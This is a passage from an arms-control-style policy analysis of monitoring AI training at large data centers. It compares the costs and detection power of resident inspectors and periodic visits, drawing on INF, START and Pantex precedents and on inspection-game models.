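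Most large American data centers belong to companies, which the Constitution protects from their own government. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the Fifth requires compensation when the government takes private property. The Office of Technology Assessment listed both among the constraints on inspections under START. The Magna plant also belonged to a private company, Hercules, but Hercules made missile motors for the government and so had an obvious reason to cooperate. An AI company with few government contracts might challenge the inspections in court.

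Congress could require operators to admit inspectors as a condition of a license to run a large cluster, much as nuclear plants have to accept resident inspectors from their regulator. Under the American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, officials instead ask the owner for consent first and seek a warrant if the owner refuses. That might work for a single visit, but a permanent post needs an arrangement that does not depend on repeated warrants. The government could also pay for the space and for computing lost through no fault of the operator, which would answer part of the Fifth Amendment objection.

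Searches of employees raise a separate problem, because a foreign official would be searching an American's bag. The simplest solution is for the host's guards to do the search while inspectors choose the person and watch. The inspectors would lose little as long as they could ask for a second search.

Some data centers are in countries that may not be parties to the agreement. In May 2025 President Trump announced plans for large AI campuses in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Brookings warns that such sites are subject to local law, which may let the host government demand data or change how the site operates. Even if the United States promised to admit Chinese inspectors, the host government could keep them out by refusing them visas.

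The INF Treaty faced a similar problem because American missiles stood in several Western European countries. Those countries agreed in advance to inspections on their territory. The United States remained the "inspected party" even at sites abroad, according to the text printed in the Dutch government's treaty series, Tractatenblad (1988). An AI agreement could likewise make the state whose company controls the chips answer for them, while the country where they are located promises entry, visas and safe passage. However, the European countries accepted only visits, and a Gulf state might want much more in return for a permanent Chinese inspection post.

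### What governments and companies had accepted by late 2026

Governments have gained more access to AI models than to the buildings where companies train them. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June executive order that set up a voluntary framework giving the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models until July 1. American companies have accepted a large role for their own government, under some pressure, but resident inspectors from China would be much harder to accept. Testing a finished model also does not show how much computation went into it.

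International commitments are weaker. On November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google and Meta did not sign, nor did the United States and China, the two states whose consent matters most for resident inspectors.

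Export controls provide a closer precedent for foreign inspectors inside a data center. In 2024 the US Commerce Department opened its "validated end user" program to data centers abroad. An approved operator could import American AI chips without a license for each shipment, but it had to agree to on-site reviews by US officials. The operator accepted inspection because it wanted the chips, and the United States did not offer to open its own sites to inspection in return.

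This kind of bargain could put visiting inspectors, and perhaps residents, into Gulf data centers well before any treaty with China, and they would get practice counting chips and working beside a private operator. It is a poor model for an agreement between the United States and China, because China makes its own AI chips and would ask what it could inspect in return.

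## What a permanent presence costs

Hosting Soviet inspectors in Utah cost the United States considerably more than keeping its own inspectors at Votkinsk, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990). The report came out about two years after the posts opened.

| American costs, in millions | 1990 dollars | 2026 dollars |
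|---|---|---|
| Setting up at Votkinsk | 45 to 50 | 116 to 129 |
| Setting up at Magna | 105 to 110 | 271 to 284 |
| Running Votkinsk, per year | 10 to 20 | 26 to 52 |
| Running Magna, per year | 20 to 30 | 52 to 77 |

The last column adjusts for inflation using the American consumer price index. The Minneapolis Fed's *Consumer Price Index, 1913-* gives an average of 130.7 for 1990, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) gives 337.5 for October 2026, so each 1990 dollar becomes $2.58. The index tracks the prices of what households buy, so it is only a rough guide to the cost of engineers and scanners.

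At Votkinsk, CargoScan probably accounted for most of the set-up cost, at roughly $40 million including research. At Magna, securing communications near the plant, so that Soviet inspectors could not pick up information unrelated to missiles, reportedly cost about $100 million. The gate, roads and everything else apparently cost only $5 million to $10 million.

The Office of Technology Assessment found that preparing sites was also the major cost of on-site inspections generally, and that most of the money went on limiting what foreign inspectors could learn. It estimated that preparing some tens of American sites for START might cost a few hundred million dollars, or very roughly $10 million each. Magna cost ten times that average because of what was nearby. A data center's cost would probably be closer to Magna's than to the average, since a rival would want to steal much of what is inside.

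### Who paid for what

The inspecting country paid its own people, flew them to an agreed point of entry and bought its own sensors. The host built the fences and roads, and paid for escorts, meals and travel inside its borders. The Congressional Budget Office also expected the host to provide lodging, but the inspecting country paid for it.

Hosting took more people than inspecting. Each three-week rotation at Magna needed 50 to 60 Americans to look after at most 30 Soviets, whereas a rotation at Votkinsk needed 30 Americans. The hosts needed interpreters at all hours and guards to protect the visitors and stop them from spying. Staffing was the main running cost. At Votkinsk, with about 15 rotations a year, pay and flights cost $10 million to $12 million in 1990 dollars.

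These figures leave out all Soviet spending. We can approximate the full cost of one post by adding what the United States spent as the inspector at Votkinsk to what it spent as the host at Magna. In 2026 dollars, the total is about $400 million to set up the post and between $77 million and $129 million a year to run it. A post could cost less. The Soviets used no X-ray machine, and they saved money by flying many of their inspectors on Aeroflot, a commercial airline, though this made the inspectors' arrival less of a surprise.

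### A year at Votkinsk or hundreds of visits

For a short-notice visit to a Soviet base, the Congressional Budget Office assumed ten inspectors on site for two to seven days. Their pay and expenses came to between $10,000 and $35,000, and their transport to between $12,000 and $80,000, for a total of $22,000 to $115,000. These are again 1990 dollars. Dividing the cost of a year at Votkinsk by the cost of a visit gives the number of visits the same money would have bought:

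- At least: $10 million ÷ $115,000 = 87 visits
- At most: $20 million ÷ $22,000 = 909 visits

No treaty allowed anything like 900 visits. The INF Treaty gave each side 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, and the American ones cost a total of $1 million to $2 million a year. Votkinsk therefore cost between 5 and 20 times as much as a year of short-notice inspections.

Resident inspectors were expensive because they worked so many days. Thirty people at a site all year provide about 11,000 inspector-days, which at Votkinsk cost roughly $900 to $1,800 each. A visiting inspector's day cost between $700 and $4,500, depending mostly on how many days the cost of the team's flight was spread over. If a monitoring regime needs someone at the site every day, replacing residents with a series of short visits would save nothing.

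The ratio of 90 to 900 also omits several costs:

- It leaves out the $45 million to $50 million for setting up at Votkinsk.
- It leaves out preparation for visits, which the Congressional Budget Office put at $250,000 to $1 million for each American base.
- Its upper end assumes short visits, with one team inspecting several sites on a single trip. Most INF visits took a full seven days, which would lower the maximum to about 430.
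- It ignores disruption. A single inspection of a factory could cost the host between $100,000 and $5 million in lost output and similar costs.

The cost of disruption could change the comparison. Four factory visits at $5 million each would cost as much as the highest estimate for a year at Votkinsk, where the inspectors stayed outside and production continued. But the host would bear that cost, so visits would still look cheap to an inspecting government that considered only its own budget.

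Current inspection budgets suggest that the price of a visit has roughly kept pace with inflation. The 1990 range equals $57,000 to $297,000 in today's dollars. OPCW (2025) allots €33.2 million to verification in 2026 and approves 210 inspections of the chemical industry. Since the money also pays for other inspections, each industry inspection costs at most €158,000 on average, or $182,000 at an assumed rate of $1.15 to the euro. The IAEA's *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) provides €171.4 million for nuclear verification. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari count roughly 3,000 verification activities a year in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, which works out at about €57,000, or $66,000, per activity.

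### An estimate for the example site

The cost of a monitoring post at a data center has to be estimated item by item, because the costs of monitoring missile plants don't include watching 400,000 accelerators. Most of the prices below are assumptions, and the gap between the low and high cases is deliberately wide.

For inspectors, the low case uses the 51 people in the staffing plan, 25 of whom fill the five round-the-clock positions. The high case uses 90 because it assumes that accelerators fail far more often, which keeps the gate busier.

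Andersson Sundén and colleagues put annual pay at $80,000 to $130,000 for inspectors at the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies, and at $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers working on the most advanced AI. In the low case, everyone earns $80,000. In the high case, most of the team earns $130,000 and each of the six workload engineers earns $3 million. Benefits, flights, training and living costs add $160,000 per person in the low case and $340,000 in the high case. That brings the annual cost of an ordinary inspector to $240,000 or $470,000, close to what the Congressional Budget Office's daily rates for soldiers and contractors would come to over a year in today's dollars.

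The low case has one escort or guard for each inspector, at $150,000 a year. The high case has two, which is near the ratio at Magna, at $200,000 a year.

Housing, a gatehouse and roads cost $20 million in the low estimate and $100 million in the high one. The low estimate for instruments is $50 million, about half the price of CargoScan in today's money. The high estimate is $400 million, which allows $1,000 for every accelerator. Repairs and replacements cost a fifth of the purchase price each year.

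**Security.** Protecting the rest of the site from the inspectors costs $30 million in the low case and $260 million in the high case, which is the equivalent of the communications work at Magna. Annual upkeep is a tenth of the initial cost.

**Lost computing.** At the 2025 price of an H100, chips with the example site's capacity would cost $30 billion, or $75,000 per accelerator. Buildings, power and cooling would add $10 billion, bringing the campus to $40 billion. If the chips last four years, the chips alone cost $7.5 billion a year, so $10 billion is a reasonable round value for a year's computing. The low case assumes that the operator loses 0.1 percent of that computing to inspections, or about nine hours at full capacity, and the high case assumes 5 percent.

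| Millions of 2026 dollars | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Housing, gatehouse and roads | 20 | 100 |
| Instruments | 50 | 400 |
| Security work | 30 | 260 |
| **Total to set up** | **100** | **760** |
| Inspectors' pay | 4 | 29 |
| Benefits, travel and living costs | 8 | 31 |
| Escorts and guards | 8 | 36 |
| Repairing and replacing instruments | 10 | 80 |
| Security upkeep | 3 | 26 |
| **Running cost per year** | **33** | **202** |
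| Lost computing per year | 10 | 500 |
| **Total per year** | **43** | **702** |

The cost of monitoring the missile plants suggests that the low case is optimistic. A similar post would cost at least $77 million to run today, while the low case assumes $33 million for a team larger than the 30 inspectors at Votkinsk. About $100 million a year, excluding the cost of lost computing, seems a better single guess.

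The table also leaves out the cost of research on instruments that don't exist yet. Research for the INF Treaty cost $50 million to $100 million in 1990 dollars. The parties to an AI agreement would have to pay for similar work once, however many sites the agreement covered.

### Ten, thirty and a hundred sites

The next table multiplies the estimate by the number of sites and shows what the campuses themselves would cost to build.

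| Billions of 2026 dollars | Set-up | Running cost per year | With lost computing | Building the campuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 site | 0.1 to 0.76 | 0.03 to 0.2 | 0.04 to 0.7 | 40 |
| 10 sites | 1 to 7.6 | 0.3 to 2 | 0.4 to 7 | 400 |
| 30 sites | 3 to 23 | 1 to 6 | 1.3 to 21 | 1,200 |
| 100 sites | 10 to 76 | 3.3 to 20 | 4.3 to 70 | 4,000 |

Setting up an inspection post would add 0.25 to 1.9 percent to the cost of the campus. A company that can raise $40 billion for a data center could afford that, so cost is a weak argument against inspecting the largest sites.

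The row for 100 sites is less realistic than the others. A hundred campuses of this size would need 100 gigawatts, about five times what all the sites on Epoch AI's list can draw combined. An agreement that covered 100 sites soon would therefore include many smaller ones. Each smaller site would lose less computing, but its team would not shrink in proportion, because somebody still has to watch the cameras at night. A site with a tenth of the accelerators might need about 40 inspectors instead of 51, which makes staffing nearly eight times as expensive per chip. This is another reason to gather chips into fewer places.

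Negotiators may also end up with fewer monitoring posts than they expect. In 1990 the Congressional Budget Office assumed that START would put permanent monitors at four or five plants in each country, at a running cost to the United States of $80 million to $210 million a year. The final treaty provided for monitors at three plants in total.

Even a few posts would be expensive compared with the budgets of existing inspectorates. An international agency would probably bear the costs of pay, support and instrument repairs, which come to $22 million a year per site in the low case and $140 million in the high case. The IAEA's verification budget is about $197 million at the same assumed exchange rate, out of a regular budget of €442.1 million. The verification budget would pay for nine posts in the low case and one in the high case. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, the agency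 covers more than 1,300 facilities. The OPCW's verification budget, about $38 million out of a total of €82.9 million, would not pay for two posts even in the low case.

Governments keep these agencies small. The IAEA's members kept its 2026 regular budget at the 2025 level, with no increase for inflation, while demand for its services was rising. An AI inspectorate with 30 posts would need $660 million to $4.2 billion a year on the same basis, so it could not simply become a new department of an existing agency.

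### Lost computing decides the answer

In the high case, lost computing makes up $500 million of the $702 million annual cost. Each percentage point of the site's capacity is worth $100 million a year, more than the inspectors' pay in either case. To make the post cheaper, a designer should therefore try to reduce how often inspections stop the machines before trying to save on salaries.

Paying the six workload engineers $3 million a year each would cost $18 million. The site produces computing worth that much in 16 hours, so better engineers would pay for themselves if they prevented one day of unnecessary shutdown a year. Government pay rules are therefore a bigger obstacle to matching industry salaries than the money is.

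The method of checking affects the cost even more. If the verifier repeats 1 percent of the declared work on trusted machines, somebody has to provide roughly 1 percent of the site's capacity, at about $100 million a year. Random checks on stored fingerprints of data can use far less capacity. Slower links between groups of chips could make permitted training much less efficient, and the loss could then exceed the 5 percent in the high case.

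Resident inspectors may also reduce lost computing time. If a row of 2,560 accelerators has to stay off for 12 hours after a tamper alarm, until a visiting team arrives, the stoppage costs about $88,000. One such alarm a day would cost $32 million a year, almost the entire running cost of the low case, so a resident team that cleared alarms within minutes would nearly pay for itself. With only one alarm a month, residents would save about $1 million a year, and visiting inspectors would be much cheaper.

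A complete shutdown of the site would cost about $10 billion a year, less the electricity saved. Whether this counts as a cost of verification depends on what the agreement forbids. The Congressional Budget Office left the destruction of American chemical weapons out of its estimates of treaty costs because Congress had already ordered it. Similarly, if the agreement bans all AI work at the site, the loss comes from the ban, and guarding the idle chips adds little to the cost. But if the agreement permits inference and the chips are off only because inspectors can't tell inference from training, the whole loss is a cost of verification. It would then be easy to justify spending a few hundred million dollars to develop an instrument that can tell them apart.

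### Who might pay

Under the INF division of costs, the inspecting state would pay for its team and instruments, and the host would pay for escorts and security. The host would presumably also cover the cost of lost computing, or leave it to the operator. The host's share of the annual total would be about half in the low case and 80 percent in the high case. This division works well enough if each country hosts similar sites. If nearly all the sites were in the United States, Americans would pay for most of a system that mainly reassured China.

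The Chemical Weapons Convention makes states reimburse the cost of verifying their own chemical weapons and former production plants. This raises little money now that the declared weapons are gone. The OPCW expects about €248,000 from this source in 2026, less than 1 percent of its verification spending. Under the same principle, countries would pay for AI inspections according to how many AI chips they have. This income should be steadier, since the inspections would continue for as long as the chips were in use.

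Most of the OPCW's money comes from annual dues, as does the IAEA's regular budget. The IAEA's *Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget for 2026* divides the cost of safeguards between states that pay a base rate and "shielded" states that pay less. Dues spread the cost across many states, but they often arrive late. The EU has complained that €124.2 million of the IAEA's regular contributions remained unpaid, nearly a third of the amount due for 2025. At the OPCW, 32 states were in arrears in November 2025. An agency can postpone a periodic inspection when money runs short, but a gap of even one day at a resident post could make the inspectors repeat their inventory.

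A fee on accelerators would be more dependable. The operator would pay between $80 and $500 a year for each accelerator, at most 0.7 percent of the accelerator's price, to cover the running cost of the example site. The fee should go to a common fund that keeps a year's spending in reserve, so that an operator could not threaten the inspectors' salaries during a dispute. Smaller sites would need a higher fee per accelerator or a subsidy from larger sites.

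Governments would have little budgetary reason to pay for the monitoring themselves. The Congressional Budget Office expected the arms treaties of 1990 to eventually save at least $9 billion a year in defense spending and cost at most about $0.7 billion a year for verification and compliance. An AI agreement would offer no such saving, because companies pay for most of the data centers and might pay less tax if they had to leave chips idle.

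Compensation for lost computing needs a separate rule, because the payments could be large and either side might cause a stoppage. The rule for CargoScan breakdowns made each side bear the consequences of its own faults, and an AI agreement could apply the same principle to financial losses. The inspecting side would pay for computing lost through its faulty instruments or missed deadlines, and the host would bear losses caused by blocked cameras or unexplained repairs. Each hour that the whole site stands idle would cost $1.1 million, so both sides would have a strong reason to keep the equipment working.

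## Whether permanent presence detects more than periodic visits

For the price of a year of monitoring at Votkinsk, the United States could have paid for roughly 90 to 900 short visits. Resident inspectors are worth the extra money only if they detect violations that visitors would miss or find too late. Nobody has measured either advantage at a data center, so the comparison has to start from a simple model.

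### The chance of arriving during a run

Suppose inspectors arrive unannounced at random times, r times a year on average. A forbidden run lasts T years, and inspectors who arrive during the run recognize it with probability q. The probability that they catch it before it ends is

P = 1 − exp(−rTq)

Here rTq is the average number of successful visits during a run of that length, and the formula gives the probability of at least one. With 12 visits a year, inspectors would catch a 30-day run with probability 0.63 if they always recognize training when they see it, and 0.39 if they recognize it half the time. If they never recognize it (q = 0), neither more frequent visits nor permanent presence would help them catch a run.

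The value of q depends on the workload instruments, which have had few realistic tests. This value may also fall over time. MIRI warns that indirect ways of monitoring chips are hard to secure against an adversary, especially as training becomes more efficient and easier to distribute.

The length of the run depends on the limit in the agreement. The next table assumes that the example site puts every chip on one forbidden run and stops as soon as it reaches the limit, and that inspectors always recognize training.

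| Limit on a run | Time to reach it | Caught with 12 visits a year | With 52 | With 365 | Visits a year for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 42 minutes | 0.1% | 0.4% | 3% | 29,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 7 hours | 1% | 4% | 25% | 2,900 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.9 days | 9% | 34% | 94% | 290 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 29 days | 61% | 98% | Nearly 100% | 29 |

Weekly visits would be enough for a limit of 10^27 FLOP, but at 10^25 even daily visits would miss three runs out of four. Splitting a large run into small ones would not help the host avoid detection, because a hundred runs of 10^25 take as long as one run of 10^27, and visitors are just as likely to catch at least one. But a host that needs only one run of 10^25 could probably complete it undetected.

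Resident inspectors are present for the whole run, but they still need time to notice it, check it and have the chips switched off. If that takes 30 minutes, the example site will have done 72 percent of a 10^24 run, and if it takes an hour, the run will be over. Under a limit of 10^25, they have most of a working day before the run ends, and under 10^26 they have almost three days, enough to consult both governments. Under 10^27, weekly visitors would find the run after about seven days on average, with a quarter of the work done, so residents would add little.

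### Hiding a run on a few racks

A cautious host would probably use a small share of its chips for the run and leave the rest on ordinary work. On 1 percent of the chips, 10^24 operations take almost three days instead of 42 minutes, but an inspector who checks one rack at random has only a 1 percent chance of picking one used for the run.

These two effects cancel out. The work takes up about 4,300 of the site's nearly 55 million rack-hours a year, however the host spreads it. Inspectors would need to make about 29,000 random checks of single racks a year, or 80 a day, for a 90 percent chance of checking a rack while it is doing the work.

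If a pair of inspectors needs ten minutes per check, 80 checks a day would take 13 hours and require about six more staff. A resident team could manage that, assuming one short reading is enough to recognize training. The host might stop the training run whenever it saw the inspectors coming, but it would then have to stop every 18 minutes on average. Visiting inspectors could make the same number of checks, but only during a few days each month, and the host could train on the other days.

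### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the host has no warning. In practice, a foreign team has to land at an airport and drive to the site. The operator could use those hours to save and stop the run, then restart it after the team had left. Large training programs regularly save their progress in case of hardware failures, so the pause would do little harm. Without records of what the chips did earlier, the 61 percent in the table could fall almost to zero.

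A predictable schedule has the same weakness. Twelve evenly spaced visits a year are about 30.4 days apart. The example site could start a 10^27 run when one team left and finish a day and a half before the next arrived.

The formula also treats each visit as an independent chance to recognize the run, but a disguise that works against an instrument on Monday will probably work again on Tuesday. Suppose half of all disguises work every time. Residents would then catch at most half of all runs, and monthly visitors would catch 31 percent of 30-day runs instead of 39 percent. With an instrument that recognizes 90 percent of disguises, monthly visitors would catch 56 percent, more than residents could with the instrument that misses half. Spending on better instruments may therefore increase detection more than spending on residents.

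The comparison also leaves out false alarms. If inspectors visit 30 sites every month and wrongly suspect a violation on 1 percent of visits, they will raise three or four false alarms a year. The governments would have to investigate each one without knowing beforehand that it was false.

### When the evidence outlasts the run

Visits become far more useful if instruments record what the chips are doing and the host can't alter the records. The next inspection team can then find a run that ended weeks ago, provided the records show enough to recognize it. If visits came at random times and averaged one a month, inspectors would discover a run 30 days after it started on average, and within three months in 95 percent of cases. A 42-minute run would be as easy to find as a long one if the instruments had captured it.

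Records also remove the danger of a regular schedule, because the host gains nothing by waiting for a team to leave. Evenly spaced visits will bring a team within a month of the start of any run, while random visits might leave a gap of several months.

Residents' remaining advantage is speed. In the month before a visiting team arrived, the example site could perform another 10^27 operations, enough for a thousand runs of 10^24 operations each. Residents who read the records every day would cut that to about 35 runs. An instrument that sent its readings to the inspecting country would do the same without residents, but a host might refuse to let that much information leave the site.

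How much the delay in detecting a violation matters depends on what the host can do with the result. Inspectors who find a forbidden missile can demand its destruction, but by the time they discover a forbidden training run, the host may have copied the model file to places they will never see. The Office of Technology Assessment described broad agreement in the United States that START inspections should at least detect militarily significant violations in time for corrective action. After a forbidden training run, the other side may be able to do little except resume its own training.

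Negotiators can gain time by setting the limit well below the level they consider dangerous. If the limit is 10^24 but a model becomes dangerous only at 10^26, the example site could still get from one to the other in less than three days using every chip. If other checks limited the host to 1 percent of its chips, it would need more than nine months, and inspectors who visited monthly and had good records would almost certainly discover the run before it reached the dangerous level.

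Residents could also protect the records from tampering, though some of this work doesn't require people. If the instruments send the inspecting country a fingerprint of each record as soon as the record is made, the host can't change it later without creating a mismatch. But the host could still disconnect a probe, feed it a false signal, or cut its power and blame a fault. Residents who answer alarms within minutes would be better able than later visitors to tell sabotage from a breakdown.

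Nobody knows how much harder resident inspectors would make this kind of sabotage. Governments could test it before negotiating by hiring a skilled team to attack the same instruments twice, once with guards in the building and once with only monthly visits.

### Cheating as a game

A host that wants to cheat and its inspectors will adapt to each other. Game theorists call this an inspection game. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) traces the idea to work by Dresher in 1962 and Kuhn in 1963 on monitoring arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union.

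In the simplest model, the host gains G if it cheats successfully and loses L if inspectors catch it. The host should expect to lose by cheating if the chance of detection is greater than G ÷ (G + L). If the gain and the loss are equal, that threshold is 50 percent. Weekly visits would catch only 4 percent of training runs of 10^25 FLOP, so they would deter the host only if it stood to lose more than about 24 times what it could gain.

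The Office of Technology Assessment points out that deterring a cheater may take less than making cheating impossible. But Daley considers the possibility that a large enough lead in AI would give a country a lasting and decisive advantage. A government that believed this might accept almost any risk of detection. More inspectors would then help mainly if they could stop a training run, because the threat of exposure would no longer be enough to deter it.

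Dresher's own game adds a quota by giving the inspector a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods. The host can count the inspections and may cheat in at most one period. With two weeks and one inspection, an inspector who always came in the same week would let the host cheat safely in the other, so both sides have to choose at random. If the host would gain as much from success as it would lose from getting caught, the inspector should come in the first week one time in three.

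With 12 inspections over 52 weeks, the best plan gives the inspector a 22 percent chance of coming in the first week. The simpler formula gives a 21 percent chance of catching a week-long run with 12 visits a year. The results are close because 12 visits cover little of the year, however well they are timed.

The main practical lesson is that an agreement that relies on visits should not set a fixed annual number. According to *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), an inspector who can commit to a random plan in advance will keep the host honest for as long as inspections remain. Once the inspector has used them all, the host can cheat freely until the next year. Resident inspectors avoid this problem. If the agreement relies on visits, the parties could hold a draw every day to decide whether to send a team, so that even a site that has just had a visit might get another the next morning.

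Later versions of the game are closer to the problem at a data center. *Recursive Inspection Games* cites work by Avenhaus and Canty in which the inspector gains by detecting a violation sooner. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes a version by Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus with false alarms, missed violations and a fixed target detection time. For an AI agreement, the natural target would be the time a site needs to reach the limit.

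### Random and continuous monitoring of missile silos

Sandia National Laboratories, which does engineering for the US nuclear weapons program, compared random inspections with continuous monitoring in detail in *Ballistic Missile Silo Door Monitoring Analysis* (Edenburn and Trost, 2000). The study examined how inspectors could detect Russia secretly putting warheads back on 154 SS-18 missiles that were due to have their warheads removed before being destroyed. It assumed that Russia could rearm eight missiles a day and would need 12 hours for each one, so rearming all 154 would take 19 days.

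START allowed ten warhead inspections a year. Edenburn and Trost calculated that ten inspections of single silos would have slightly less than a 25 percent chance of discovering the rearming before it was complete, but the next inspection after that would almost certainly discover it. They then looked for ways to get a 90 percent chance of discovering it before Russia had rearmed 30 missiles, which would take less than four days.

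| Method | Silo inspections needed per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open random silos and count warheads | 2,000 | $20 million |
| Read a tamper-protected sensor on random silo doors | 2,000 | $4.5 million |
| Photograph random silos from a satellite | 9,000 | $46 million |
| Keep teams at the missile fields and pass every silo at least every 12 hours | Continuous | $44.9 million |
| Fit every door with a sensor that reports by satellite | Continuous | $3.6 million |

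The difference between 2,000 and 9,000 inspections shows how much lasting evidence helps. A satellite can detect that the silo is open only if it passes over at that time, but a door sensor records the opening, so an inspector can find it later. At a data center, a recording of the chips' work would serve the same purpose as the door sensor.

Edenburn and Trost also found that timing inspections at random mattered less when inspectors could confirm what had happened earlier. Their calculation suggests that an AI agreement with trustworthy records could rely on regular visits.

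Resident teams and unattended sensors both met the target, but the resident teams would have cost about 12 times as much. However, Edenburn and Trost did not calculate the effects of false alarms, breakdowns or attempts to defeat the sensors. They considered unattended sensors the most uncertain option on those points and wanted them tested extensively before anyone relied on them. A silo door is also far easier to monitor than a computation because it is either open or shut. Engineers would have to develop a similarly clear signal for AI training before the cost advantage applied to data centers.

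### Residents and monthly visitors at Pantex

In the late 1990s, the US Energy Department compared permanent presence with visits at Pantex, the Texas plant that dismantles US nuclear warheads. Russian inspectors would have had to confirm that the dismantling was real without learning how to build the weapons. The department rated four arrangements, first assuming that inspectors would learn no weapon design secrets, then assuming that they could make more revealing radiation measurements.

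| Arrangement | Confidence without design secrets | Confidence with revealing measurements | Running cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly visits to the storage area | Low | Moderate | $1.5 million |
| The same visits, plus residents at the gate of the dismantling area | Moderate | High | $7.0 million |
| Monthly visits that follow warheads to the door of the room where workers take them apart | Moderate | Moderate to high | $2.5 million |
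| The same, with inspectors also watching the work, directly or by camera | Moderate | High | $2.5 million |

Resident inspectors at the plant gate cost almost three times as much as visiting inspectors who followed warheads through the plant. The residents provided the same confidence as the visitors when measurements revealed no design secrets, and slightly more when they did. Better measurements increased confidence under every arrangement, often by more than using resident inspectors did.

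The department expected Russia to resist a permanent presence, and rated both the arrangement with residents and watching the work as hard to negotiate. It considered monthly visits to storage easy to negotiate if they revealed no design secrets, but these provided the least confidence. Preparing for residents would also take about two years, compared with about one year for visits to storage.

These ratings were subjective judgments, and the department did not calculate the chance of catching a violation. Visiting inspectors would also have had an easier task than checking for secret training. The United States would have wanted to prove that it was dismantling warheads, and the plutonium from each one would have stayed in storage for inspectors to measure. The plan called for twelve five-day visits, eight with 30 days' notice and four with 48 hours' notice. Either notice period would give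 a data center ample time to stop a forbidden run.

The Pantex comparison does apply to what inspectors may see. Resident inspectors who stay outside the data halls, as the Americans stayed outside the plant at Votkinsk, could easily provide less assurance than a team that visits monthly with access to the halls and the instruments' records. Negotiators who can win only one concession from the host should probably ask for access rather than a permanent presence.

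### People first or instruments first

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes relying mainly on human inspectors. Under its "Whole-Lab Inspection" plan, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They could question employees, examine hardware, and read internal messages, code and records of computing jobs, but could not change anything. AI agents would help them search this material. The article argues that the plan needs no new technology because companies already keep most of these records for their own use.

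The proposal's greatest strength is that inspectors could detect the preparation for a run as well as the run itself. A 42-minute run may take weeks to prepare, as engineers collect data, write code and try out smaller versions. If the preparation lasted 60 days and left clear traces, inspectors who visited at random times, averaging once a month, would have an 86 percent chance of arriving before the run began. Residents who read the project's messages every day would have a better chance, and could act before the host had a forbidden model to copy. They could also check compliance with rules that can't be written as limits on the number of operations, such as a ban on letting AI systems design their successors.

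AI Frontiers goes too far in suggesting that detecting forbidden runs this way might be "largely trivial". The inspectors would read records that the company controls, and a government running a secret project could keep it out of the company's ordinary messaging system. Forging a consistent false history for hundreds of employees would be difficult, but a small, disciplined team might need to hide much less. The inspectors would also see the company's most valuable methods. According to the article, rival states can already steal these, but that is a weak reason to expect either government to hand them over.

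A team at Uppsala University would begin with instruments. Andersson Sundén and colleagues analyzed 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Chennery and colleagues found that international institutions seldom supplied the inspectors in two-party treaties but did so for about half the mechanisms in treaties with more parties. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom the parties sent to each other. Only two-party treaties had clauses that protected a state's own satellites and sensors from interference.

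From this, Andersson Sundén and colleagues develop a plan with three parts:

- A worldwide network would continuously collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud services, along with readings that companies volunteer.
- Inspectors would visit when the network found an anomaly or a state asked them to, and would make routine visits to the most important sites.
- Some anomalies would trigger a challenge inspection automatically. In the past, states have often failed to demand one when the suspected violator had a powerful protector.

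The automatic trigger is a good idea for any AI agreement, with or without resident inspectors, because it removes a political decision that could take weeks. The treaty data provide weaker support for putting instruments first. Institutions supplied the inspectors for only about 21 of the 99 mechanisms, so the comparison of remote monitoring is based on a small group. An institution that watches hundreds of sites also has more reason to use cameras than two rivals who each watch a few. Most importantly, the data cover what negotiators agreed to and don't measure which methods caught more violations.

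The plan's distant instruments could also miss a forbidden training run, which may hardly change a busy data center's electricity use. An underground nuclear test is easier to detect from far away because it sends out shock waves that the international monitoring network, with its 337 facilities, can pick up. Visits triggered by anomalies would work much better if the plan included probes and taps inside the halls. The main disadvantages compared with a resident post would then be the travel time and whatever the host could do to the instruments before the team arrived.

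Harack and colleagues also rely mainly on special verification hardware inside data centers. Daley imagines a joint technical office that would receive tamper-evident records from companies, compare them with chip inventories and ask for access when something looked wrong. The agreement in his example requires large training runs to be declared and monitored but doesn't ban them. A delay of a few weeks might be tolerable under that agreement, which is meant to spare each side a strategic surprise, but it would be much harder to accept under a ban on models that either side considered dangerous.

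These designs can be combined. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats verification based on oversight, proof and infrastructure as complementary, and notes that the mechanisms vary in maturity. An agreement reached soon would have to rely on people because the instruments are not ready. It could allow periodic visits to replace resident inspectors at a site once the instruments had passed a trial there. The trial could use disguised test runs, like those for checking residents' alertness, and compare how many the residents detected with how many a remote team detected.

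### Moving the violation somewhere else

Even perfect detection at one site may only lead the host to cheat at another. The Office of Technology Assessment expected that frequent and thorough enough inspections of declared missile sites might drive cheating elsewhere, possibly making it harder and more expensive. The office found no general way to calculate how many inspections a given level of confidence requires.

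How much a violator is slowed by moving to another site depends on that site's size. A campus with a hundredth of the example site's computing power would need almost eight years for a run of 10^27 operations. Forcing a violator to move there would slow it a hundredfold, which is about the slowdown Scher and Thiergart want verification and enforcement to achieve. But the smaller site could perform 10^24 operations in less than three days. Resident posts at the largest sites could therefore make a high limit very hard to break, but they would barely hinder a host that wanted to break a low one.

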